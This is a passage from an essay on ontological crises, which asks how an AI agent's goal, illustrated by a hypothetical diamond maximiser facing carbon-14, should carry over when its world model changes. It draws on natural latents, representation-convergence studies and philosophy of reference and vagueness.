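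The choice can still matter. Suppose someone offers the agent either a permanent place on the middle square or a lottery ticket with a 40% chance of the second square and a 60% chance of the right end. If the middle square is worth 0.503, the agent should take it. If the agent's goal meant "one step from the left end", the middle square is worth 0 and the agent should take the ticket, but if the goal meant "away from the ends and no further right than the middle", the middle square is worth 1. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor.

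De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point. Each of the old squares returns to itself at least 85% of the time, but the new middle square does so only 28% of the time. It otherwise ends up mostly on a neighbouring square, because the old model has too few squares to keep it separate.

He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also leaves open how to handle models with time steps of different lengths, which matters for carbon-14. Over one year, a carbon-14 atom has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of turning into nitrogen, so it behaves almost exactly like one of the old model's type-6 atoms, which never change. Over 5,700 years, the chance is one half. A map that had to reproduce yearly predictions would probably count carbon-14 as almost entirely carbon, while a map for much longer steps might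 not, and nuclear physics doesn't determine which step length to use.

### What a finer model leaves open

The smaller of Thomas Colthurst's two comments (2013) on de Blanc's paper is that an agent seldom has to construct the map, because evidence for a new model usually suggests it too. Special relativity limited relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also included rules for combining velocities and for working out how acceleration changes them. At low speeds these rules give almost the same answers as the old ones, so physicists could see which old quantities matched which new ones. Similarly, chemists who learned about nuclei also learned that an element's place in the periodic table is its number of protons.

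This makes many ontological crises less alarming than de Blanc's bare tables suggest. But even when the mapping between two models is well understood, one old concept can correspond to two new ones. In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the same for every observer, and the masses of two objects add up. In relativity, rest mass is the same for every observer but doesn't simply add up, while relativistic mass adds up but depends on the observer. Suppose an agent wants to accumulate as much mass as possible. Accelerating its stockpile to 87% of the speed of light would double the relativistic mass without changing the rest mass of each object. Physicists can calculate both quantities, but the agent can't learn from those calculations which one it wanted.

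Colthurst's larger comment concerns refinement. Suppose an agent lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. It then learns that there are really a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten inside each old one. If it gives each new position the utility of the old one that contains it, positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3 and position 40 is worth 4. Colthurst doubts that the agent wants utility to rise in steps like this. A smooth rise, such as x/10 for position x, seems closer to the original goal.

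An agent at position 30 can move to 39 if it gives up 0.5. On the staircase it would refuse, because the move gains it nothing, but on the smooth version the move gains it 0.9, so it should accept. However precisely the agent measures its position, it won't learn from this whether it should move.

Colthurst suggests requiring the average utility of the ten new positions to equal the utility of the old position that contained them. The staircase passes this test, but so does x/10 − 0.45, which ranks every option exactly as x/10 does. To choose between them, he would give every possible utility function a prior probability and pick the most probable one that passes. The prior would express what he calls meta-preferences, such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple functions.

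These meta-preferences are further assumptions, and Colthurst thinks mathematics can supply only some of them. He imagines a robot that its designers made risk-averse about one resource and that later discovers a second. Its old utility function doesn't determine how cautious it should be about the second resource. He says there is no predetermined right answer, and that designers must give a robot good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function.

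A reader replied that de Blanc's map is probabilistic, so the staircase isn't inevitable. If position 38 maps to old position 3 with probability 0.6 and to old position 4 with probability 0.4, it is worth 3.4, and utility can rise gradually as the probabilities shift. The reply is correct, but it moves the choice into the probabilities. In de Blanc's method they come from a rule about how well the models predict each other, and an agent could accept that rule for prediction without accepting it as an account of what it wants. (Whether the leftover choice has a right answer at all is a separate question.)

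### Concepts that every adequate model contains

De Blanc's method searches for the best available translation, even if it is a poor one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure in advance that a concept will translate. They begin with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's problem that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures.

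For example, a sealed tank has two gauges, each of which shows "high" half the time and "low" half the time. The two agree 90% of the time. In Alice's model, the tank has a hidden level, and each gauge independently misreads it about 5.3% of the time. Bob's model has no hidden level. The first gauge shows "high" or "low" at random, and the second copies it with a 10% error rate. Every possible pair of readings has the same probability in Alice's model as in Bob's, so a million more readings would not favour either model.

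Suppose Alice wants the tank to be high and has to switch to Bob's model. When both gauges show "high", her old model gives a high level a probability of 99.7%, so she can be fairly content. When the gauges disagree, her old model gives a high level a probability of one half, and Bob's model has no tank level that this probability could refer to. If someone could open the tank, both models would need to cover a third observation, and their predictions for it might differ.

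Alice's level is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed. Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. They assume that Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of these observations, though the two may disagree about other probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell then define two conditions on a latent variable Λ.

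The first is *mediation*, which means that Λ explains everything the two parts have to do with each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. The second condition is *redundancy*, which means that either part is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent variable that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Measuring any small region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so two regions some distance apart give nearly the same estimate. Once you know the temperature, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about the motions in the other.

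Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem applies when Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Under that condition, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

The first half of the proof assumes that Alice's latent satisfies redundancy. X₁ and X₂ then each reveal it, so it is part of the information they share. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so it contains all of that shared information and must determine Alice's latent. The second half assumes that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

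In the tank example, Bob uses the first gauge as his latent. Alice uses the tank's level, which explains why the gauges agree. But she can't work out the level for certain from either gauge, so it fails redundancy. She therefore has no guarantee that it carries over to Bob's model, even though the two models agree on predictions.

When the theorem applies and Alice's concept is a function f of Bob's, a goal U(Λ) becomes U(f(Λ′)), where Λ′ is Bob's latent. Unlike the corridor map, this map contains only zeros and ones, so there are no intermediate values to interpret. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that this could matter for values because people care about latent variables in their models of the world, such as their friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime. People cared about such things long before anyone knew about quantum fields. If these concepts are natural latents,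 a mind with a very different model could still represent them.

Ordinary diamond probably qualifies. Either of two chips from a natural diamond is enough to tell what the stone is made of, so any model that explains why the chips are alike must represent the material somehow. But the theorem covers only observations on which the two models agree, and the diamond maximiser's models disagree about whether the atoms in the carbon-14 film will last. An agent usually replaces its model because some of the old predictions failed, and its goal is likely to be unclear in some of the same cases.

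### When the conditions hold only approximately

Few real quantities satisfy both conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of their theorems that allow for error. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always have the same winner, and someone who has seen only one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

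Exact natural latents are fragile. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers two observers who each see the same random bit. If the second observer's bit has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh random one, the mutual information between their bits falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the information they can each compute while being certain that their answers match falls from 1 bit to 0.

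The article also gives figures that fit the two gauges. They share 0.531 bits of information, but the simplest hidden variable that fully explains their agreement carries 0.873 bits about them. By a formula in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), the difference of 0.342 bits must be information about the hidden variable that a person can't get from one gauge alone, with half of it missing from each gauge.

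For some quantities, this shortfall never goes away. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information however many rolls she started with. But after a million rolls each, the missing half-bit concerns differences of less than a thousandth, and few goals depend on differences that small.

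Disagreement about predictions can do more than noise to stop concepts from carrying over. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. Yet the message is a natural latent for the first agent, while the second has nothing to represent because it expects the input and output to share no information.

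This may reflect the measure more than natural latents, since the two agents disagree about almost everything the channel will do. The article also shows that constructing the latent variables by redrawing each observation at random given the others limits how far apart those variables can be, though the limit is loose when there are many observations. Still, an agent whose new model makes nearly the same predictions as its old one can't assume that its old concepts carry over.

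### Which surviving concept the goal was about

Even if an agent's concepts translate perfectly into its new model, the agent still has to know which one its goal used. If "good" is a natural latent, so that very different minds can all represent it, "seems good but is actually bad" may be one too. The goal could have used either concept, or a combination such as "good, or bad in a way that nobody notices". The agent's designers face the same problem if they look for "good" inside the model.

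The broad and narrow interpretations of diamond raise the same problem. If the carbon-14 film is split in two, the agent can learn from either piece that the nuclei have six protons and eight neutrons and are unstable. It can therefore recover both "six protons" and "six protons and stable" from any piece of the film, and neither concept is harder to translate than the other. Natural latents would guarantee that the agent keeps both interpretations, but they don't give it a reason to prefer one.

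Other things people care about may fail the test altogether. For example, someone might secretly enjoy a concert without leaving any evidence that two separate observers could each use to work that out.

### Do trained networks develop the same concepts?

Researchers can check whether what these theorems describe happens in practice. Wentworth and Lorell think that minds do share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as neural networks trained on different kinds of data become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way.

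A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, so researchers can measure which inputs have similar representations. Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures and language models the captions. For each picture, they compared the ten pictures closest to it with the ten captions closest to its caption. The two sets overlapped more for more capable language models.

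Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this test detects only coarse similarities. With so few pictures, both models may match one car with another because there is nothing closer. With millions to choose from, the vision model might match the car with one in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, and the overlap stayed steady when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

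Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raise the further problem that larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of inputs and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs mostly stopped rising with size. The networks' representations still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the match extends beyond close neighbours to the links that join all the inputs into a single tree, but is much weaker for distances.

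Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that much of this dispute is about measurement. Two models can pass a lenient test, such as placing the same inputs near each other, and fail a strict one, such as placing them at the same distances. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of Koepke's drop to the fact that ten neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows. They found that about 88% of the tree links shared by the models they studied join an input to its nearest neighbour, so You's large-scale test mostly repeats the small-scale one. Gröger's correction can also remove a trend by itself, and in one family of language models it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. Shi and colleagues think it is still open whether whole representations converge.

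The best-supported finding is that capable networks represent at least roughly the same things as alike. That would be enough for an agent to recognise an ordinary diamond. It would help less with a borderline case, where the agent may need to know how far the case is from the clear examples, because the evidence for similarities between networks is weakest for distances.

Similar representations don't always come from understanding the same things, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on reasoning problems, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The models' similarity was 0.897 on problems they all failed and 0.830 on problems they all solved. If they were alike because they had grasped the same reality, one would expect higher similarity on the problems they solved. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) found a more favourable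 result in networks that read electrical activity in the brain. Their representations grew more alike as they got better at decoding standard features of the recordings, though the study covered only 14 models and six people.

An agent in an ontological crisis differs from these networks because its old and new models belong to the same history. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested how long the effects of a network's history last. He trained pairs of identical small networks to recognise handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, the other learned 5 to 9 first, and then both received the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks became almost equally accurate, but they still disagreed about roughly 3% of the images and had measurably different representations. In a longer run with five pairs,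 the difference had not faded after 50,000 further training steps. Mutlu's networks are tiny, but they show that identical later training doesn't always erase the effects of earlier training.

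## Questions that remain after all the facts are known

An agent that has translated every old concept into its new model can still be unsure which of those concepts its goal referred to. The diamond maximiser, for example, has measured everything there is to measure about the carbon-14 film and still doesn't know whether the film counts as diamond.

A *conceptual question* is one that stays open even when someone knows all the observable facts. Such a question might be answerable by careful thought, have an answer that nobody can find, or be *indeterminate*, meaning that no answer is correct until someone adopts one.

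Yudkowsky compares the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person to the question of whether carbon-14 is carbon, because both arise in the same way. While people dealt only with whole human minds, "person" could be an all-or-nothing category. Once they learn that minds have parts, they can see that a chimpanzee has some of them, such as planning and empathy, and lacks others. Carbon-14 likewise has carbon's protons but two more neutrons than usual. Anyone who redefines the old category in terms of the parts has to decide whether it includes these cases. Defining a person as anything with a frontal cortex above a certain size would exclude the chimpanzee before anyone had discussed how to treat chimpanzees.

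The pairing doesn't show that either question is indeterminate. People who disagree about chimpanzees usually think the other side is mistaken. But scientists have often had to apply an old word to something its earlier users never imagined, and in some of these cases we can separate what the scientists discovered from what they decided.

### How isotopes came to share an element

Chemists faced the diamond maximiser's question a century ago. Soddy described isotopes as chemically identical when he coined the word in late 1913 (Kragh, 2011, *The isotope effect*), and chemists then argued over whether they were (Nye, 2015, *Philosopher-Scientists at the Interface of Physics and Chemistry*). Friedrich Paneth and Georg von Hevesy agreed with Soddy because isotopes could replace each other in crystals and in electrochemical reactions. Kasimir Fajans thought that isotopes were only very similar.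 He used an argument from an unpublished paper by Michael Polanyi, which predicted that two substances of different atomic weight would have different free energies (roughly, the energy available to drive a reaction).

This was partly an empirical question, and Fajans had the stronger case on that part. But Paneth and Hevesy's view had prevailed by the early 1920s, when chemists defined isotopes by their shared atomic number and their chemical inseparability. In 1932 Harold Urey discovered deuterium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen whose chemistry differs noticeably from that of ordinary hydrogen. Polanyi later pointed out that chemists responded by quietly dropping inseparability as a strict requirement. They continued to count deuterium as hydrogen.

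Chemists discovered that some atoms have the same nuclear charge but different weights, and that the difference has small chemical effects. Treating such atoms as one element looks more like a decision than a discovery, because chemists kept doing it after one of their reasons, that the atoms were chemically inseparable, turned out to be false. Hendry would presumably reply that nuclear charge was what mattered all along and that inseparability was only a rough sign of it.

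People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how to classify things. *What is a chemical element?* (2017) criticizes the current recommendations of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry and proposes defining an element by its whole nucleus. Each isotope would then be a separate element, and the periodic table would become a table of isotopes. A chemist could accept or reject this definition without disputing any measurement.

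### What Newton meant by "mass"

Newton's "mass" has two successors in relativity, rest mass and relativistic mass. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the American philosopher Hartry Field considered which of them Newton had been talking about. The question is difficult because Newtonians believed several things about mass, and no single quantity in relativity fits them all.

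| Newtonian claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| An object's mass is the same for every observer | True | False |
| An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True |
| Both of these claims together | False | False |
| Of two objects speeding up in the same way, the one with more mass needs more force | True | True |

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that there is no determinate fact about which quantity the word referred to, and that it "partially referred" to both. A sentence about mass is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. Oddly, this makes the conjunction of the first two claims false, although neither claim is false by itself.

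Physicists discovered that rest mass and relativistic mass are different quantities, and how each behaves. They also had to choose which one to call "mass", and most now use the word for rest mass. That choice does not affect any instrument's reading. On Field's account, if an agent that wanted mass accelerated its stockpile, raising the stockpile's relativistic mass but not its rest mass, the agent would neither clearly serve its old goal nor clearly fail to.

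Newtonians had no occasion to say which mass they meant, because the two are almost equal at everyday speeds. For a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, they differ by about four parts in a thousand trillion. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that scientific definitions are often imprecise in this way, because nothing determines which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of its terms. He thinks this is normally harmless, since it doesn't normally make reference indeterminate. "Mass" would then be an exception, and "carbon" in the diamond maximiser's goal might be another.

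Some philosophers deny that "mass" is an exception, including John Earman and Arthur Fine, who replied to Field in their 1977 paper *Against Indeterminacy*. One way to make their case is to write relativity in four dimensions, with time as the fourth. Momentum is then rest mass multiplied by a four-dimensional velocity, so rest mass satisfies both of the claims that had seemed to require different quantities. This makes rest mass look like the natural successor to Newton's mass. But "momentum" and "velocity" no longer mean quite what they meant to Newton, so we may now face the same choice of interpretation with those words.

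Thomas Kuhn took a more radical view. In a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes, he grants that Einstein's laws yield laws of a Newtonian form at low speeds, but denies that these are Newton's laws. If he is right, an agent with a Newtonian goal may have wanted something that neither relativistic quantity supplies.

Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, offers a less sweeping test, under which a term in physics succeeds in referring if one can specify what it refers to within the range where the theory is accurate. This test would protect "mass" from Kuhn's conclusion, but it seems less useful for choosing between its two successors, because they are almost equal within that range.

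### Jade, topaz and ruby

In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte argues that scientists often do what the physicists did with "mass". They investigate samples, find that the samples belong to several kinds that the old word could have named, and then refine the word. On his account, scientists discover the facts about the samples, but a sentence such as "whales are mammals, not fish" became true partly because biologists changed what the words meant.

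His best-known example is jade. Levy summarises the story in a review also called *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*. For thousands of years Chinese craftsmen carved a stone that mineralogists now call nephrite. Then they encountered another stone with very similar properties. They saw at once that it was different, but after some debate they called it jade as well.

European chemists later drew the same distinction. According to *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. British and French troops looted Beijing's Summer Palace in 1860, and many of its carvings ended up in Europe. Damour found that the intensely green carvings had a different chemical composition, and in 1863 he named their mineral jadeite. He had discovered that there were two minerals, but continuing to call both of them "jade" was a decision.

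LaPorte compares this with two other gems. "Topaz" originally applied only to a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. They did not extend "ruby" to stones with a ruby's structure but a different colour. The structural facts were equally clear in both cases, and they didn't force either choice.

The well-known jade story is open to doubt. Hughes, Galibert and colleagues, in *Burmese Jade*, say that people historically applied the word to various ornamental stones suitable for carving, though most importantly to nephrite. Barnes (2018) says that "jade" and the Chinese *yu* mean something closer to "valuable stone" than to a specific kind of stone. If the word was already that broad, it covered jadeite from the start, and nobody had to decide whether to include it. Chinese also has a separate term, *fei cui*, for jadeite, the newer gem. Lotus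 Gemology's *From Fei Cui to Jadeite and Back* describes the term as more than a thousand years old. Levy suspects that calling both stones jade may mean no more than calling koalas bears. *Do we need two notions of natural kind* (2018) argues that LaPorte's analysis of the word fails to remove the inconsistencies in earlier accounts.

Even if LaPorte is right, some answers about what a word covers are wrong. Levy explains that on this view biologists could have decided either way on whether whales are fish, but could not rightly have decided that they are rodents. Similarly, the diamond maximiser's old goal may leave open whether carbon-14 counts, but it excludes glass. If the agent filled its warehouse with glass, it would be wrong about its goal on any reasonable interpretation.

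LaPorte also sees a steady tendency for people to remove vagueness from their concepts. A reviewer of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this, and can't think of any benefit in persuading people that birds are dinosaurs. Most people can leave such a question open indefinitely, but an agent about to turn all its material into one isotope or the other can't, because its choice will favour one interpretation whether or not it has adopted one.

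### Parfit's empty questions

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some questions about a person's survival can remain after all the facts are known. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he begins with a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club or started a new one? Suppose that the old rules don't cover revival, and that no law or other fact supports either description. Someone could then know everything that happened and still not be able to say whether it is the same club. Parfit calls such a question *empty*. Both answers describe the same events, so they aren't rival accounts of what happened.

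He then imagines surgeons who replace some of his cells with cells modelled on those of the actress Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. If they replace very few, he wakes up much as he was. If they replace all of them, the person who wakes up is like Garbo and has nothing of Parfit in her. The cases between these extremes form a long series, each differing from the next by a few cells. It is hard to believe that any one of these small differences separates surviving from dying. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the series, "Will I survive?" is an empty question. Before the operation he could know which cells the surgeons would replace, and what the person afterwards would remember and want. Deciding whether to call that person Parfit would be choosing how to describe the result.

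Most people resist this conclusion when the question is about themselves. They feel that the person who wakes up must either be them or not. Parfit thought this would be true if each person had a soul, or some other separate thing that can't be partly present. He also thought there could have been evidence for souls. Suppose a Japanese woman seems to remember living as a Bronze Age warrior and burying a bracelet beside a particular standing stone. Archaeologists then dig there and find the bracelet in ground that nobody has disturbed for two thousand years. Enough cases like that would support the view that something carries a person from one life to another. Parfit believed there is no good evidence of this kind.

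Observation can therefore provide evidence about whether a question is empty, even if it can't answer an empty question. That won't help much with carbon-14, because nobody suspects that some carbon atoms contain an undetected ingredient that makes them real carbon.

Parfit still thought it mattered what the surgeons do. He argued that what matters in survival is how much of someone's memory, character and intentions carries on, which is a matter of degree, rather than personal identity. An agent whose goal mentioned a particular person's survival might find that its question about identity is empty and still have to work out how much to care about each case in the series. Similarly, there may be an answer to how bad it is to hurt a chimpanzee even if the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person is empty.

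### Valuing warmth after learning what heat is

Sometimes a discovery seems to show that the thing someone values doesn't exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, much as most people want their friends to be happy and not just seem happy. When they learn what heat is, some of them despair and say, "There is really no such thing as heat," because they picture particles bouncing around and feel no warmth at the thought.

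Yudkowsky argues that saying warmth is only moving particles, though it sounds like physics, makes a claim about value, that nobody should feel about moving particles as they used to feel about warmth. Physicists can establish what heat consists of, but someone who despairs over their findings and someone who doesn't can both accept them as true.

Consistency can't tell an agent confused by the discovery whether to drop warmth or to value particle motion in its place. To see why, suppose that some fuel can either produce 10 units of warmth or power a concert worth 4. (The numbers are invented.)

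| What the agent will do | Value to an agent that has dropped warmth | Value to an agent that values particle motion |
|---|---|---|
| Drop warmth and hold the concert | 4 | 4 |
| Value particle motion and heat the house | 0 | 10 |

An agent that has dropped warmth prefers to stay as it is, because 4 is more than 0, and so does an agent that values particle motion, because 10 is more than 4. Neither could argue the other out of its position by pointing to a contradiction. The confused agent wants to stop being confused, and either outcome would achieve that. It can't use the table to choose between them, because it would first have to know which column to read.

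Yudkowsky recommends that when something valuable turns out to be made of parts, we value the parts arranged in that way unless there is some further reason against it. For example, nobody is upset to learn that a sock is made of woven thread. He also suggests imagining that one had always known the truth and that nobody had ever suggested being upset about it. People who grew up knowing what heat is would probably value it anyway. He offers this as an appeal to the intuitions that a confused person still has, not as a proof, and it would not persuade an agent that had already stopped valuing warmth.

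The default works well for the first step of the diamond maximiser's crisis. Basic carbon atoms turn out to be nuclei and electrons, so the agent should value those, and it has no reason to give up on diamond. The default is less useful for carbon-14, because the result of imagining that one had always known about isotopes may depend on how chemists chose to classify them in the 1920s. Students today learn that carbon-14 is carbon, which seems to favour the broad interpretation. If chemists had adopted a table of isotopes instead, the same exercise might give the opposite result.

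The default also gives no single answer when an old concept covered two different things. Suppose that people who value warmth had always counted the heat of a chilli pepper along with the heat of a fireplace. A fire makes particles move faster. A cold chilli doesn't, but it contains capsaicin, which activates a nerve receptor that also responds to high temperatures. Yudkowsky allows that these people might recognise two physical kinds of valuable warmth, or might come to feel differently about one of them. The receptor explains why they grouped chillies with fires, but some could take this to show that the shared sensation was what mattered, while others could conclude that chillies had only given them a false sense of warmth.

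These people must also choose how much of their old outlook to keep. Before they knew about particle motion, they might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory on its value. They could now look for the nearest thing to a valuable fluid, perhaps electricity, but Yudkowsky thinks it more sensible to return to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory. He is less sure what to do with theories that didn't depend on a factual mistake. Someone who believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air could adapt her theory to atoms or rebuild it from her basic feelings about ownership. He considers both starting points reasonable, and either would leave her consistent.

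### Whether the answer was there all along

All these cases look different if the underlying structure of things fixes what words refer to, as Hoefer and Martí (2019) argue in *Water has a microstructural essence after all*. They rely on arguments from ignorance and error. People can talk about a substance while knowing very little about it or holding false beliefs about it, so what they are talking about can't depend on whether it fits their beliefs. If that is right, the chemists of the 1920s may have discovered what "carbon" had meant all along and been wrong to think they were choosing its meaning.

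LaPorte agrees that people name kinds by pointing at samples. He answers the objection that every sample belongs to many kinds by saying that whoever does the naming can specify what sort of kind they mean. For example, *Tyrannosaurus rex* is the *species* to which a certain fossil belongs, so the name doesn't apply to dinosaurs in general. The diamond maximiser's designers could have done something similar by defining carbon as the *element* in their sample, which would have excluded "gemstone" and "black powder". But "element" was itself ambiguous, because the designers had never heard of isotopes, and chemists later had to settle whether isotopes of different weights belong to the same element.

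Putnam also said that whether iron made of a single isotope is the same substance as natural iron "may depend on our interests", a remark that Hacking (2007) quotes in a paper on how Putnam's theory of natural kinds differs from that of the philosopher Saul Kripke.

Timothy Williamson, another British philosopher, gave a different reason to think that there is always an answer. In *Vagueness* (1994), he argues that even the vaguest words have sharp boundaries, but that people can't know where they are. His argument can be adapted to isotopes by supposing that the sentence "a half-life of 5,700 years is long" is neither true nor false.

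1. The sentence is true if such a half-life is long, and false if it isn't.
2. Since the sentence isn't true, such a half-life isn't long.
3. Since the sentence isn't false, it is not the case that such a half-life isn't long.

The last two lines contradict each other, so the supposition must be wrong and the sentence is either true or false. Opponents usually reject the first line. On Field's approach, for example, a sentence can fail to be true because it holds on only one of two readings, but it doesn't follow that things are not as the sentence says.

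Williamson also explains why nobody could find the boundary. Suppose that "long" begins at 5,650 years. The boundary depends on countless details of how people use the word, and if they had used it slightly differently, it might have been at 5,750. People would then have been just as confident that 5,700 years is long, but they would have been wrong. Someone who judges such a case correctly is therefore right by luck and doesn't have knowledge.

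This explanation suits words like "long" and "heap", whose cases lie along a scale, but choosing between proton number and stability doesn't involve finding a point on one. Williamson's logical argument would still apply, but it is harder to see how the designers' habits could have selected one interpretation when they had never heard of neutrons. Many philosophers can't accept that even "heap" has a hidden boundary. They have difficulty saying which step of the argument fails, though, because each alternative to Williamson's view rejects something that seems obvious about truth.

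Someone who believes in independent evaluative facts can stay out of this dispute about words. Two biologists may agree that "person" has no definite application to chimpanzees and still disagree about whether it is wrong to keep one in a laboratory cage. If there is a truth about that, one of them is mistaken, however vague "person" may be. Parfit himself later defended such truths at length. The view is plausible for questions about suffering, but not for questions about isotopes. It is also hard to apply to an agent's existing goal. If the evaluative facts implied that diamond is worthless, an agent that followed them would stop making diamond. It would have replaced its goal instead of finding out what the goal had meant.

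### An unknowable answer and no answer

Even if the diamond maximiser had every fact about its designers, their use of words and the film, it would still have to choose between the carbon-14 process, worth 100 or 0 depending on the interpretation, and the carbon-12 process, worth 60 either way. Williamson might say that one interpretation is correct but the maximiser will never know which, while LaPorte might say that neither is correct until someone decides.

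If Williamson is right, the agent can give each interpretation a probability, say 0.5. It then prefers the carbon-12 process, which has an expected utility of 60 compared with 50. Further observation can't move that probability, so it has no value. (Before the agent had studied how its designers used the word, the facts about use might have moved the probability, even if they could never have given it knowledge.)

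If LaPorte is right, there is no correct interpretation for observations to support, so the value of looking is again zero. In either case, waiting a year would leave the agent worse off by 4.

| | One interpretation is correct, but nobody can know which | Neither interpretation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Value of any further observation | 0 | 0 |
| Value of asking a being that knows every truth | 20 | 0 |
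| Loss if the agent chooses carbon-12 and the broad interpretation is correct | 40 | Does not arise |
| Loss if the agent chooses carbon-14 and the narrow interpretation is correct | 60 | Does not arise |

The 20 is the average of 100 and 60, minus the 60 that the agent expects without help. The agent can't gain it, because no such being is available, but the figure reflects a real difference between the columns. In the first column, the agent has something to regret, because half the time it picks the worse process for its goal and never finds out. In the second, it can still blunder by making glass, or by adopting the narrow interpretation and then running the carbon-14 process, but it can't be mistaken in preferring one interpretation to the other. If two diamond maximisers with identical histories chose different interpretations, Williamson would have to say that one of them had got its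 own goal wrong, and LaPorte could say that neither had.

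## Whether reflection can answer what observation cannot

Suppose the diamond maximiser finds another entry in its designers' notebook: "Carbon-14 counts if the 87,653rd digit of π is odd." If the agent has already settled that its designers' intentions decide what counts, this entry determines whether carbon-14 does, though the agent doesn't yet know the answer. It could find out by calculating the digit, but not by experimenting on the carbon-14 film.

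Delaying can therefore be worthwhile even when all the observable facts are known and a question is still open, if the agent uses the time to think. The digit is an easy case because anyone can calculate it, yet the usual theory of evidence doesn't cover even that. It is much less clear whether thinking could also settle what ought to count as diamond.

### Why a perfect Bayesian gains nothing by thinking

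*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output when you know exactly what program it runs. If a coin toss you haven't seen determined the program's input, your uncertainty is *empirical*, and you have to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and you haven't done the calculation, your uncertainty is *logical*, and you can reduce it without observing anything.

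Probability theory doesn't allow logical uncertainty. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is odd. "The digit is odd" then follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent that obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is odd as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is even, the agent must be just as sure that it is even. Either way, the agent must give "the digit is odd" a probability of 1 or 0 before calculating the digit, and the calculation can't change that probability.

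This gives the wrong value for thinking. If the agent starts at 0.5, the carbon-14 process is worth 50 and the carbon-12 process 60. Calculating the digit first would let it get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, so the calculation is worth 20. In the standard model it is worth nothing, because a perfect Bayesian already knows the digit. The model also gives no value to any argument that only draws out what someone's beliefs imply. This result depends on idealising the agent. Real agents can't see every consequence of their beliefs, so they may still have plenty to gain from thinking.

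### Probabilities that change through thought

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, also proposed letting probabilities change through thinking alone. He called these *dynamic* probabilities and applied the idea to chess. A player can see every piece and knows all the rules, so she has all the information she needs to work out who would win with perfect play. The probability she assigns to winning still changes as she examines more moves.

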